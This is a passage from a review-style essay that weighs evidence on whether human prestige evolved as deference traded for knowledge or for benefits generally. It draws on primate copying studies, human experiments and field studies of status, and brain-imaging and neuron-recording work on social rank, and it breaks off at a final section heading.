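Copying is another sign of prestige, though it needn't involve deference. In a study by Horner and colleagues, chimpanzees put plastic tokens into one of two containers for equal rewards, and they copied a female who was at once older, higher-ranking and more successful than the other model. The researchers argue that the chimpanzees didn't copy her out of fear, since they had sat no further from her than from the other model while watching. They had sat no closer to her either, so there was no sign that they gave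 her anything in return for a better view.

Lee and Yamamoto cite *Chimpanzees copy dominant and knowledgeable individuals* (Kendal, Hopper and colleagues, 2015) as evidence that chimpanzees choose knowledgeable models over dominant ones, but its title mentions both qualities, so rank may matter as well. They also cite work in which vervets and brown capuchins did not necessarily copy the dominant individual. *The influence of task difficulty, social tolerance and model success*, a study of Barbary macaques, mentions reports of long-tailed macaques copying the most productive and proficient tool-users. Some other primates therefore seem to prefer competent models.

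### The experiment that Lee and Yamamoto propose

Lee and Yamamoto's puzzle-box experiment would test for these signs of prestige together in chimpanzees and bonobos. If a trained animal drew more grooming and company, researchers would then test whether others preferred to copy it and whether it had more success starting group decisions, such as when to move. An animal that gained in all these ways would have something much closer to human prestige than one that only received more grooming.

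They expect a new skill to raise a bonobo's standing more than a chimpanzee's, because chimpanzee hierarchies depend more on aggression. They also expect skills that feed others to bring more prestige than skills that feed only the performer, especially in bonobos. Skills that others can learn should bring more prestige than skills they can't, especially in chimpanzees.

The later rhesus and baboon studies carried out parts of this proposal. Blersch and colleagues tested whether control of food changed a female's contacts and rank, and O'Hearn and colleagues also studied the period after the food stopped. Neither team compared a learnable skill with an unlearnable one, or food for the performer alone with food for everyone. Neither tested whether groupmates copied the provider on other tasks or followed it when the group moved.

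Researchers could adapt the zoo version of O'Hearn and colleagues' box for these comparisons. It had one pipe for the specialist's peanuts, another for everyone else's, and a lever that the experimenters could lock. Researchers could feed the specialist alone or the whole group, and in each case let the lever work for everyone or only for the specialist. The most revealing condition would be the one in which only the specialist could work the lever and only the specialist was fed. If chimpanzees still sought out a low-ranking specialist, neither food nor the chance to learn that task would explain it. They might still hope to learn other things from the specialist, so researchers would also need to test whether their interest lasted after the specialist had failed at several new tasks.

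## What people give deference for: knowledge, or benefits of any kind

If prestige evolved as deference given in exchange for knowledge, a generous neighbour with nothing to teach should receive much less of it than a teacher. If people defer in exchange for benefits of any kind, he could receive just as much. Knowledge is harder to separate from other benefits in humans than in chimpanzees, because a good hunter usually feeds the people he teaches. With chimpanzees, an experimenter can lock a lever so that they get food from a skilled groupmate but learn nothing from that groupmate.

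### How strongly people favour those whom others already copy

Morgan and colleagues measured how far people let other people's choices guide their own. Their key quantity is prestige sensitivity, an exponent s in a formula for choosing whom to copy. Leaving out distance, which also matters in their model, the weight that someone gives to a possible choice is:

(1 + P)^s

P is an individual's prestige, which grows each time somebody copies them. The chance of choosing that individual is their weight divided by the total weight of everyone available.

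Suppose people have copied Ana nine times and Ben four times, so that 1 + P is 10 for Ana and 5 for Ben. If s is 0, both have a weight of 1 and prestige makes no difference. If s is 1, Ana's weight is twice Ben's. If s is 2.76, her weight is 2^2.76, or about 6.8, times his.

An exponent above 1 also makes an early lead grow. When s is 1, Ana can expect two of every three new copies, which roughly preserves the 10-to-5 ratio. When s is 2.76, she can expect about 87% of them, and each new copy makes the next one more likely.

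Morgan and colleagues explored this feedback in a simulation of 400 equally skilled individuals. At each step, an individual either invented a new belief or copied someone else's, and the beliefs had no practical value. Influence was spread fairly evenly when s was low. When distance didn't matter and s was 1.5 or more, the whole population ended up copying one individual, whose only advantage was an early lead.

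So a large following is weak evidence that someone has anything to teach. The review *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* argues that the more people rely on one another's judgements, the further status can drift from quality. The learning theory is compatible with some drift, as long as followers are right often enough to make copying worthwhile.

### Judging dots for money

To measure s in people, Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 participants through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and put them in 80 groups of ten. Each participant saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. Of the 80 dots, 42 were always one colour, and participants chose correctly about 65% of the time.

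Participants made ten judgements alone. In each of the next 40 rounds they made their own judgement and then had to choose a group member, whose answer became their final one. An anonymous table showed how often people had copied each member so far. It also showed each member's accuracy over the last one, three, five or ten rounds, depending on the group. Participants earned more when they and the people they copied were right.

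Many participants dropped out or timed out, which left 20,035 decisions by 638 people. The estimate of s was 2.76 (95% credible interval 2.61 to 2.91). Influence within groups became very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal prestige and 1 when one person has all of it, averaged 0.47.

People relied on prestige much less when they had better information about accuracy:

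| Past judgements shown | Weight of prestige relative to accuracy | Mean Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

These weights come from a slightly different formula that Morgan and colleagues fitted to the experimental data. It sums a small equal share for everyone, a share that depends on prestige and a share that depends on accuracy. The prestige share uses P^s instead of (1 + P)^s. For example, one of ten equally accurate people might have been copied nine times and the others four times each. With one past judgement shown, a typical participant would copy the most-copied person about 41% of the time. With ten shown, this falls to about 21%, still about twice the 10% expected from random choice.

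Inequality in influence didn't fall in proportion to the weight of prestige, because people were even more sensitive to differences in accuracy. The exponent for accuracy was 22.35, so the most accurate person in a group gained nearly all the influence that accuracy could bring. A few people can therefore dominate a group's decisions both because others follow skill directly and because they follow the crowd.

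Prestige was also a poor guide to accuracy when participants relied on it most, which was when the table showed only one past judgement. In that case, someone whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the group average ended up with about 8% more prestige, and the credible interval included zero. When the table showed ten past judgements, the difference was about 51%. Followers need some direct evidence of skill before their combined choices can identify skilled people. Even so, a weak signal from many people may be more useful than one past judgement, which could easily have been a lucky guess.

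This pattern fits Henrich and Gil-White's account of prestige-biased learning. But participants received a finished answer that was worth money, and copying it did not make them better at judging dots. Morgan and colleagues call this deferring, though nobody had to give way to, help or praise anyone. The experiment is good evidence about how people choose a source of information, but it did not test whether they trade deference for access to an expert.

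### Whether natural selection would favour this sensitivity

Morgan and colleagues then let prestige sensitivity evolve in a second simulation. In each generation, 2,000 individuals in groups of 20 did 40 rounds of a task. Most could solve between 20% and 80% of the rounds. Every individual inherited a sensitivity to prestige, a sensitivity to accuracy and a relative weight for the two. Those who deferred to abler groupmates had more offspring.

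After 5,000 generations, prestige sensitivity settled at around 3 and accuracy sensitivity at around 20, close to the 2.76 and 22.35 the researchers had measured in people. According to the simulation, both should also rise modestly as information improves. Morgan and colleagues found the same rise when they reanalysed the experiment. This success is more impressive than the first match because they had not expected the rise and had no reason to look for it beforehand.

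Simulated individuals always evolved to put more weight on prestige than on accuracy, but people did so only when they saw a single past judgement. Across the four levels of information, the relative weights of the two cues in the simulations and in people tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.89, though four points are too few for this to be strong evidence.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have reason to be wary of prestige because irrelevant factors can distort it in real life, though they couldn't in the simulation. This is plausible, but the table in the experiment was anonymous, so good looks, fame and family connections couldn't distort prestige there either. Participants must have brought their wariness with them, perhaps from experience.

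The same doubt applies to the sensitivities that did match. Selection in the simulation favors the rule that best identifies able groupmates, and participants who want a bonus are looking for the same rule. Someone who has learned that popular sources tend to be right could have an exponent near 3 without having inherited it. A useful follow-up would put people in groups whose most-copied members are usually wrong, then move them to new groups and measure s again. If s had dropped sharply, experience would explain much of its value.

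The simulation shows that selection could favour a strong sensitivity to prestige, but it can't show whether that sensitivity is new to humans, because it includes no ancestral primate psychology. Its individuals had no attraction to high rank, no fear of strong groupmates and no food to exchange, and they had to defer to somebody in every round. Starting the simulated population with a monkey's attraction to rank might not settle the question either. If populations with different starting points all reached about 3, we couldn't tell from the final value where they began.

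The simulation also does not require the benefit to be knowledge. "Ability" is just how much an individual gains from whoever it chooses, so it could equally represent the chance that a patron will share food in a bad year, with no change to the mathematics. Morgan and colleagues accept that the value leaders bring to their followers need not be accurate information, and suggest it could instead be generosity, diplomacy or leadership.

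### Whom Fijian villagers ask for advice

In real villages, people choose experts without seeing scores. Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people live mainly by fishing, gathering on the shore and growing yams and cassava. In 2006, interviewers asked villagers who was best at, or knew most about, fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Two years later, they asked whom each villager would go to for advice on each subject. The gap made it unlikely that people were just repeating their earlier answers.

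The main analysis covered about 65 people in two villages, who form 4,160 possible pairings of one person with another as adviser. Reputation within a field had by far the largest effect on who was sought out:

| Reputation | Odds of being asked about fishing | Odds of being asked about yams | Odds of being asked about medicinal plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among the best spear fishers** | 9.9 times higher | 2.4 times higher | No clear effect |
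| **Among the best yam growers** | 2.2 times higher | 7.3 times higher | 2.5 times higher |
| **Among those who know most about medicinal plants** | – | – | 25 times higher |

The carry-over between fishing and yams was much weaker than the effect of reputation within a field, but it is hard to explain as deference in return for shared food. Gratitude for a fisherman's catch is no obvious reason to trust him about yams. The results also held when Henrich and Broesch controlled for how often two people spent time together.

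*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* takes this study to suggest that people commonly copy those who seem successful rather than those who are. In fishing, at least, perceived and actual success differed little. The villagers' combined ranking of fishermen correlated at 0.84 with the fishermen's measured efficiency, which the researchers calculated from the weights of more than 1,700 fish caught over six years. The researchers had no such measure to check perceived success against for yams or medicine.

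Some of the smaller results suggest that villagers wanted to learn things they didn't already know. For fishing and yams, they were about twice as likely to name someone of the opposite sex as someone of their own, after the analysis allowed for reputation and for the fact that both are mainly men's work. Henrich and Broesch think people had already learned most of what their own sex could teach them. If so, villagers were judging an expert by how much he could add to their knowledge, as the learning theory predicts. But the researchers had expected the opposite result and thought of this explanation afterwards.

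Education carries some general prestige on the island, but someone with ten years of schooling was about 30 times less likely to be asked about fishing than an otherwise similar person with none. Villagers seem to have considered that schooling means time away from the reef, rather than simply consulting whoever had high standing.

One result doesn't fit well with the theory that people give deference in exchange for knowledge. A reputation for knowing about fishing had no clear effect on who was asked about it, while a reputation for spearing fish had a large effect. Henrich and Broesch point out that a big catch is easier to see than knowledge. This is reasonable, but a big catch also feeds people, so it is difficult to tell whether they notice it because it is easy to see or because it provides food.

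The main difficulty is that the interviewers asked whom people would go to for advice. People who want advice about fish will name someone who knows about fish, whatever earns deference in their village. A man might consult the best spear fisher and still show more respect to a generous elder or to the hereditary chief. The interviews did not cover who gave way to whom, or who brought gifts and help. Bond and Gaoue (2020), in *Prestige and homophily predict network structure for social learning*, examined similar networks for medicinal plants. They treated the prestige of knowledge as its rarity or exclusivity, so their work can't compare knowledge with other benefits either.

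### Clubs and community groups in Cornwall

Brand and Mesoudi (2019) measured prestige and knowledge separately in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*. They recruited 30 groups of five from sports clubs, bands, chess clubs, businesses and volunteer groups in Cornwall, England. Participants answered 40 quiz questions alone and then as a team. The questions covered geography, art history, the weights of things and which language a word comes from. Each person then voted privately for a teammate to play a bonus round, with a £500 prize for the best group, and rated the others for prestige, dominance, likeability and influence on the team's answers.

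Participants could recognise knowledgeable teammates without seeing their scores, and tended to vote for those who had scored well alone. A score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the odds of nomination. But high scorers received no more prestige (coefficient −0.09, interval −0.19 to 0.01), and prestige didn't predict the vote.

The quiz was a poor test of the learning theory, so this result is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. Members of a rowing club presumably admire good rowers, and the quiz tested unrelated knowledge, such as the weight of a camel. The groups had also existed long before the study, and a short quiz was unlikely to change opinions formed over months or years. Brand and Mesoudi offer both explanations themselves.

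The vote is also a problem for the view that people grant prestige for useful abilities of any kind. Voters were choosing someone to win money for them, a benefit that required no learning, so the best quiz players should have gained at least a little prestige. But the money was only a possibility, and each member's share would have been small.

Before the quiz, participants could also name a teammate they would like to "learn from" or "learn to be like". People named by at least three teammates received higher prestige ratings (0.41) but not higher dominance ratings (−0.09). This is some of the best evidence that prestige goes with what others can learn from a person, because it comes from groups in which people know one another and care about the skill. However, the phrase "learn to be like" means the question may partly have measured prestige itself, since most of us would like to resemble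 the people we admire, whatever we admire them for.

Participants also named people with high status or influence in the group, such as captains and administrators. These people were rated higher for both prestige (0.29) and dominance (0.50). An administrator who books the hall and chases late subscriptions helps the group, but few members are likely to want to learn how to do that work. Captains, however, may well be among the best players, and Brand and Mesoudi didn't analyse the two roles separately.

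### What raises status in 14 nations

Ratings of many traits are another way to compare kinds of benefit. In *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation*, 2,751 people in 14 nations, most of them students, rated how 240 behaviours, traits and events would affect a man's or woman's status among their peers. The items included physical strength, charity work and unreliability. A separate sample of 425 Americans, after exclusions, rated what each item showed about someone's ability and willingness to benefit or harm others.

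When the researchers considered all four qualities together, the ability and the willingness to benefit others each predicted higher status, with standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had a small effect for men (0.11) and no reliable effect for women. Willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either. Together, the four ratings accounted for 90% of the variation in status.

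The researchers measured willingness, which had a separate effect on status, by asking how likely a person would be to sacrifice their own welfare for the welfare of others. Teaching seldom requires much sacrifice, since an expert still has his knowledge after sharing it, but giving away food or risking injury to defend someone does. So people seem to grant status for a readiness to make sacrifices that a pupil wouldn't usually need from a teacher. A defender of the learning theory could reply that a self-sacrificing expert is also more likely to be patient with beginners.

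The other benefit rating doesn't separate knowledge from other benefits, because raters judged whether a person was likely to be an asset or a liability to those around them. A skilled teacher, a brave neighbour and a generous host would all count as assets. Raters may also have given high scores on both scales to any trait they approved of, which would make benefits seem to explain status better than they do.

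UT Austin's summary of related findings, *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*, gives examples of criteria for status that have little to do with learning. One was the ability and willingness to protect others, as shown by bravery and physical strength. Carrying an infectious disease lowered a person's status everywhere.

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2020) noted in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* that the ratings of benefit and harm overlap heavily. Separate ratings of knowledge and other benefits could overlap too, because skilled people often provide both. Collecting them would still be worth trying, since the data are public. New raters could judge how much one could learn from a person with each of the 240 characteristics, and how much one could gain from that person without learning anything. If the first rating predicted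 status after accounting for the second, the learning theory would have much better support than it has now.

People's motives also affect their status. *Be careful what you wish for* reports five preregistered studies in which people who seemed to want status strongly received less of it, mainly because they came across as selfish. The penalty was smaller when observers knew that the person cared about others. An ambitious expert knows as much as a modest one, so this result suggests that people also consider how a high-status person is likely to treat them. But pupils might have the same concern if they expect an ambitious expert to demand more in return for lessons. The finding also implies that someone who wants admiration will often do better to hide that desire.

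### What Tsimane men gain from status

People may want deference because of the benefits it brings them. In *Why Do Men Seek Status?*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011) compared two kinds of high-status men among the Tsimane. They counted men as dominant if they were likely to win a one-to-one fight, and as prestigious if they had influence across the community. They looked at how many children each man had, how many survived, and how status might have contributed.

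Dominant men and prestigious men both had more children within marriage for their age, more surviving children and more extramarital affairs. Only prestige was also linked to lower child mortality. Prestigious men married women who had their first child at a younger age, and the analysis suggested that this was the most important link between status and reproduction. The University of California, Santa Barbara, where two of the researchers worked, named allies' support as another important link in its summary.

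These payoffs could explain why natural selection would favour a desire for prestige, but they don't show what followers get in return. von Rueden and colleagues found that both kinds of men received support from allies and deference from competitors. A competitor who gives way in a dispute over land or a marriage may be avoiding a quarrel with a man who has many friends, which is closer to how leverage or dominance works than to an exchange of deference for knowledge.

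Fear of authority is unlikely to explain that deference. *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* describes the Tsimane as a society in which no adult man has coercive authority over another and there is little material wealth to fight over. High-status men there do get help in bad times, as the service-for-prestige account predicts, but people could equally be helping an influential man in order to benefit from his knowledge.

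The word "prestige" can also cover both respect and influence. In an earlier study, *The Multiple Dimensions of Male Social Status in an Amazonian Society*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008) measured the two separately and found that partly different qualities predicted them. Skill in producing food predicted respect but not influence, while the reverse was true of acculturation, or how far a man had adopted the ways of the wider national society.

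The 2011 study used influence to measure prestige, so its results may depend less on admiration for good hunters than on the standing of men who could deal with traders and officials. Neighbours could learn from these men how to bargain in a market town, for example, but the men could also do the bargaining for them. The respect that skilled food producers received is also hard to interpret, because a good hunter can offer both lessons and meat.

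Status may help men have more children, but any effect is modest by primate standards. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* cites a comparison in which rank predicted male reproductive success about 15 times more strongly among other primates than in traditional human societies. Selection could still favour a desire for status in humans, but the comparison doesn't show whether that desire began with rank or with admiration for skill.

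### Whether knowledge can be separated from other benefits

None of these studies varied what people could learn from someone while holding constant the other benefits that person could provide. Their results therefore can't show whether deference evolved in exchange for knowledge alone or for benefits of any kind, including knowledge.

The evidence for knowledge comes mostly from studies of whom people copy or consult, such as the dot experiment and the Fijian interviews, while the evidence for wider benefits comes mostly from studies of status, respect and support. The two sets of results may therefore not conflict. People could choose advisers for their knowledge and honour benefactors for their contributions, often choosing the same few individuals for both.

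If that is right, Henrich and Gil-White's theory explains copying better than it explains honour, although its central claim is that the two are linked. The Cornish results give this claim some support, since the people others wanted to learn from also had high prestige. The quiz results show that the link can fail when the knowledge is unrelated to what a group cares about.

An experiment could test whether people defer in return for knowledge or for benefits of any kind by using puzzles with a trick that people can learn by watching. In some groups, a skilled member would solve the puzzles out of sight and share the winnings. In others, the skilled member would solve them in full view and keep the winnings, and the watchers would later earn money by solving puzzles alone. The researchers would adjust the sums so that members of both kinds of group gained equally, then let everyone give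 away part of their earnings, offer help with a dull chore and choose whose opinion to follow on an unrelated question.

If the learning theory is right, the visible solver should receive more gifts and help while there is still something to learn, and should have more influence on the unrelated question. If the broader account is right, the two solvers should do about equally well, at least in gifts and help. Adults might have learned from their teachers and employers how to treat each kind of benefactor, so the researchers would want to repeat the experiment with young children and in societies with little formal schooling.

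## What the brain systems for rank share between monkeys and humans

Monkeys and people may approach high-ranking individuals for different reasons, so similar behaviour can't show that humans inherited their admiration for experts. Chapais's idea that this admiration grew out of proto-prestige would be much more convincing if the same kinds of brain cells, connected in the same way, drew both monkeys and people to high-ranking individuals. Neuroscientists have found brain regions that respond to rank in macaques and in humans, but nearly all their experiments concern rank in general rather than the deference that individuals freely give to someone skilled.

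### What macaques give up to see a high-ranking face

Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) measured how much male rhesus macaques value the sight of other monkeys. A review, *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*, explains their method. A monkey chose between a fixed amount of juice alone and another amount that came with a picture. The researchers varied the second amount to find when the monkey chose both options equally often. For example, if he chose 100 drops alone as often as 95 drops with a picture, the picture was worth five drops to him. If it took 105 drops with the picture to match 100 alone, the picture was worth minus five.

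Male monkeys gave up juice to see photographs of high-ranking males' faces or females' hindquarters, but they needed extra juice to look at low-ranking males, according to *Neuroethology of reward and decision making*. The monkeys couldn't get food or help in a fight from a photograph, so they must have valued the sight itself or the information it usually provides.

Later work with the same task also relied on few animals. *Individual differences in social information gathering revealed through Bayesian hierarchical models* combined 206 sessions from eight males, but 143 of those came from just three of them. Individual tastes can matter a good deal in samples this small. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, two of four monkeys looked longest at female hindquarters and one at male faces, while the fourth preferred scrambled pictures to either.

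A monkey might give up juice to see a powerful male because it fears him and wants to watch an animal that could attack. The monkeys looked at female hindquarters for longer than at male faces of either rank, even though they had given up juice to see the high-ranking males, which suggests mixed feelings. But short looks don't prove fear, since a monkey may need only a moment to recognise a face.

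*Serotonin Transporter Genotype Modulates Social Reward and Punishment in Rhesus Macaques* offers another hint that the value of these pictures depends on the viewer's temperament. Monkeys with different versions of a gene that affects serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in mood and social behaviour, valued the types of picture differently (p = 0.035). But the experiment included only two monkeys with each genotype, and the statistical test compared sessions, not animals, so one unusual monkey could easily have produced the difference.

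*Shared neural coding for social hierarchy and reward value in primate amygdala* (Munuera, Rigotti and Salzman, 2018) reports recordings from single neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn what is rewarding or dangerous. In these recordings, the same groups of neurons represented both the rank of other monkeys and the value of pictures that had nothing to do with monkeys. One group responded to dominant monkeys much as it did to pictures linked with reward. Another group showed the opposite pattern slightly later. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* notes that two other regions involved in social choices, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, did not represent rank in this way.

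These neurons fit Chapais's view that a dominant animal both attracts and frightens its groupmates. They fit the learned-habit account equally well, because monkeys almost certainly learn one another's ranks from experience, and the amygdala could store what they learn about a groupmate the same way it stores what they learn about a picture. The recordings also can't show whether a monkey values a dominant groupmate for his abilities or for the help he might give.

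### Rank and the size of brain regions

A monkey's own rank may also be related to the structure of its brain. Noonan, Sallet and colleagues (2014), in *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*, scanned 25 captive rhesus macaques, 22 of them male, that lived in groups of two to five. Higher-ranking animals had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in the amygdala, the posterior hypothalamus and a part of the brainstem that includes the raphe nucleus, a source of serotonin. Lower-ranking animals had more grey matter in parts of the striatum, which is involved in learning about rewards, and in the neighbouring septum. The analysis controlled for age, weight and sex.

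Four to five months later, the researchers scanned 15 of the males again. They checked six regions on each side of the brain, and 11 of the 12 still varied with rank in the same direction. Because these were the same animals and their ranks had changed little, this shows that the measurements were fairly reliable, but not that other macaques have the same pattern. Noonan and colleagues also treated matching results on the two sides of the brain as strong evidence against chance. This assumes that the two sides are independent, but an animal with a large left amygdala will usually have a large right one too.

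The best attempt to find the pattern in other macaques failed. Testard, Brent and colleagues (2022), in *Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society*, examined the brains of 67 adults from a free-ranging group on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. They found no link between rank and brain structure, across the whole brain or in separate checks of the amygdala, hippocampus, brainstem and striatum. They also found no link when they switched to the kind of rank score that Noonan and colleagues had used.

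Testard and colleagues suggest that rank may affect captive macaques more strongly because they can't get away from a dominant cagemate or turn to many allies. Dominant acts rarely made up more than 20% of an animal's social interactions on the island, but could make up 100% in the laboratory. If this explanation is right, the brains of captive macaques may reflect the effects of dominating a cagemate, or being dominated by one, in a small space more than the effects of status in a natural group.

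Even if the original result holds up, it doesn't show whether differences in the brain lead to rank or result from it. Noonan and colleagues say either is possible. They describe an earlier experiment on vervet monkeys that comes closer to showing a cause. Raleigh and colleagues removed the dominant animal from each group and raised or lowered serotonin in one of the remaining animals. Animals with raised serotonin were more likely to become dominant. This is evidence about how a monkey rises in rank, but it doesn't explain why other monkeys might be drawn to him.

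The rank scores are a poor measure of attraction. Noonan and colleagues calculated them as the percentage of an animal's social interactions in which it was dominant, and they treated grooming as unrelated to rank. A monkey that others often groomed could therefore score lower than one that everybody avoided. The island study is more relevant because it counted grooming partners. Monkeys with more partners had a larger mid-superior temporal sulcus, an area that responds when macaques watch social scenes. The size of this area was related to how many partners groomed a monkey, but not to how many it groomed. But this link appeared only with a lenient statistical threshold, and a monkey may have many groomers because it has many relatives.

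### How people respond to better players

In human experiments, researchers can base a hierarchy on skill. Zink, Tong and colleagues (2008), in *Know Your Place*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Their 72 participants played a computer game for money and believed that their rank depended on how well they played. They occasionally saw the picture and score of a better player and a worse one. But the researchers had fixed the results and simulated the other players, as explained in *Human Brain Appears “Hard-Wired” for Hierarchy* (2008) by the US National Institute of Mental Health, where the team worked.

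Participants' brains responded more to the better player than to the worse one in several areas, including the ventral striatum and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in judgement and planning. This happened even though participants knew that the other players' scores could not affect their winnings, and the researchers had told them to ignore those scores. The ventral striatum responded as much to a possible change in the participant's own rank as to money.

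The game resembles prestige more closely than the macaque studies do, because the better player could not hurt anybody and seemed to have earned the higher rank through skill. But participants had no chance to learn from that player, ask for advice or give anything up. They may have felt envy or a wish to win instead of admiration. When ranks could change during the game, seeing other players also engaged brain areas involved in emotion and in working out what others intend, as we'd expect if participants saw the better player as a rival.

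Other experiments have found related responses when people learned the ranks for themselves. Ligneul and colleagues (2017), in *Social brains and divides*, had people compete to judge which way most arrows in a set pointed. They arranged for each participant to win about a third of the time against one opponent, half the time against another and two-thirds of the time against the last. When participants later saw the opponents' faces without competing, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in part of the superior temporal sulcus reflected the opponents' rank. This supports part of Zink and colleagues' result with a different task, but the faces again belonged to people the participants had tried to beat.

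Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, compared how people learn a social hierarchy and a nonsocial one. Amygdala activity tracked only what participants learned about the social hierarchy. Together with the recordings by Munuera and colleagues, this makes the amygdala the best candidate for a region that processes rank in both monkeys and humans. The similarity may be limited to the region involved, since the monkey experiment concerned dominance and the human experiment concerned a memorised order.

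Participants responded to rank even outside open competition, and Zink told NIMH that the processing of hierarchy therefore "seems to be hard-wired". The result doesn't establish that, because adults have spent years being graded at school, picked for teams and compared with colleagues, and could have learned the response. To find out whether it is learned or inherited, researchers would need to study very young children or people who had grown up with much less ranking.

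### Praise and money

The experiments with high-ranking faces and better players mostly concern how people and monkeys respond to someone else's status. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, studied the pursuit of prestige, which includes the pleasure of being admired. They scanned the brains of 19 people as they won money and as they learned that others thought well of them. Both rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum.

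Later findings give the basic result some support. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025) reports that people who especially liked prosocial (friendly and reciprocal) interactions had a stronger response in the striatum when expecting a social reward instead of a monetary one. The value of other people's approval therefore seems to vary from person to person, as the value of a high-ranking face may vary among monkeys.

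Neither study isolated prestige. Someone can have a good reputation for being honest or kind without being skilled at anything, and people may enjoy a compliment because it suggests a possible friendship. The studies also did not compare approval from an expert with approval from a beginner. If people want recognition of their skill in particular, they should value the expert's praise more, because an expert is better able to judge that skill.

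### Why shared activity is weak evidence of shared ancestry

The main difficulty, as Izuma and colleagues' comparison with money shows, is that praise could activate the striatum because people have learned to value it. Money also activates the striatum, and people must learn to value it because it is far too recent for natural selection to have given them a drive for it. A child might learn that compliments tend to come before help, treats and company, much as she learns what coins can buy.

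The striatum also responds to many other things. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* describes activity there when people see others receive rewards, encounter unequal rewards or learn about other people. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, pairs of people did the same estimation task in adjacent scanners, and one person's ventral striatum responded to what the other was paid. *Reputation for reciprocity engages the brain reward center* (Phan, Sripada and colleagues, 2010) linked reward regions to partners' reputations for returning favours in a game of trust. Activity in this region is therefore weak evidence of which motive produced it.

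Even a clear response to praise in the striatum is weak evidence that humans inherited a desire for approval, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the striatum would respond in 90% of experiments if the desire were inherited, and in 80% if each person had learned it. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the response, raise the probability of inheritance from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

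Overlap on a scan can also hide separate cells. Each small block of tissue in an fMRI image contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so one set could respond to praise and another to money without the scan showing any difference. According to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, most of the cells in the macaque ventral striatum that distinguish dominant from subordinate faces do not respond to a drink. Neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex also represented either the amount of juice or the value of a picture, but not both. Munuera and colleagues did find shared neurons in the amygdala, so whether the cells are separate depends on the region.

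This complicates the researchers' view, reported in Scientific American's *For the Brain, Cash Is Good, Status Is Better*, that the brain probably weighs reputation against money because it processes both in the same place. People clearly can choose between the two, but neighbouring cells may do different jobs, and the comparison could take place elsewhere.

Humans and macaques both inherited an amygdala and a striatum from a common ancestor, but they may not have inherited what these structures now do, just as birds and bats inherited forelimbs but evolved wings separately. *Social Interactions through the Eyes of Macaques and Humans* infers a "homologous social attention strategy" from similarities in how the two species look at social scenes. However, both may look first at faces simply because faces are informative, and the paper also reports differences between the species. Similar results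 from several monkey and ape species would make common descent more likely, but nearly all the brain evidence on rank comes from rhesus macaques.

Rhesus macaques are also a poor choice for studying attraction without fear, because their hierarchies are steep and their dominant animals are aggressive. A more tolerant macaque species would make a useful comparison. If its members valued seeing the faces of capable groupmates even though dominant animals posed little danger, threat would be a less likely explanation for their interest.

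### Separating admired skill from feared power

Most researchers studying the brain basis of status have not tried to separate prestige from dominance. In *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, Niazi (2026) finds that almost no human imaging experiment isolates freely given deference from rank in general. He therefore treats claims about a brain basis for prestige as extrapolation. His single-author review is selective, and he describes himself as an outsider to neuroscience, so he may have missed relevant work. But his criticism applies to all the human experiments on rank described here. He proposes an imaging study directly comparing rank gained through prestige with rank gained through dominance.

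Differences in method make it harder to fill the gap by combining existing studies. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* reports that patterns of brain activity vary with the pictures and tasks used, though the amygdala, hippocampus, striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex appear repeatedly. If one study showed participants experts, another showed them bullies, and the patterns differed, we couldn't tell whether the type of status or the task caused the difference. To find out, researchers would have to show the same participants both kinds of person in the same experiment.

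Animal research describes the circuits in more detail, but mostly for dominance. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes experiments in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out. Winners show more activity in parts of the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the anterior cingulate cortex. The overlap with the primate circuit is considerable but imperfect. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* (2025) also treats status as something that animals convey through dominant or submissive displays. A mouse that backs out of a tube has not shown anything like admiration, so even a complete account of this circuit might leave out what is distinctive about prestige.

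Recordings from monkeys with well-documented social lives could better show whether a neuron responds to the monkeys that others fear or to the ones that others seek out. For *Face responses in Amygdala and Entorhinal Cortex encode interpersonal relationships*, researchers filmed four macaque groups over three months and counted friendly, aggressive and submissive acts between every pair. They then recorded from neurons in two of the monkeys while the animals looked at photographs of monkeys they knew. Counting friendly and submissive acts separately makes it possible to test for each kind of response. Even a response to monkeys that others seek out would not be specific to skill, because monkeys also seek out relatives and friends.

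### What evidence could settle the question

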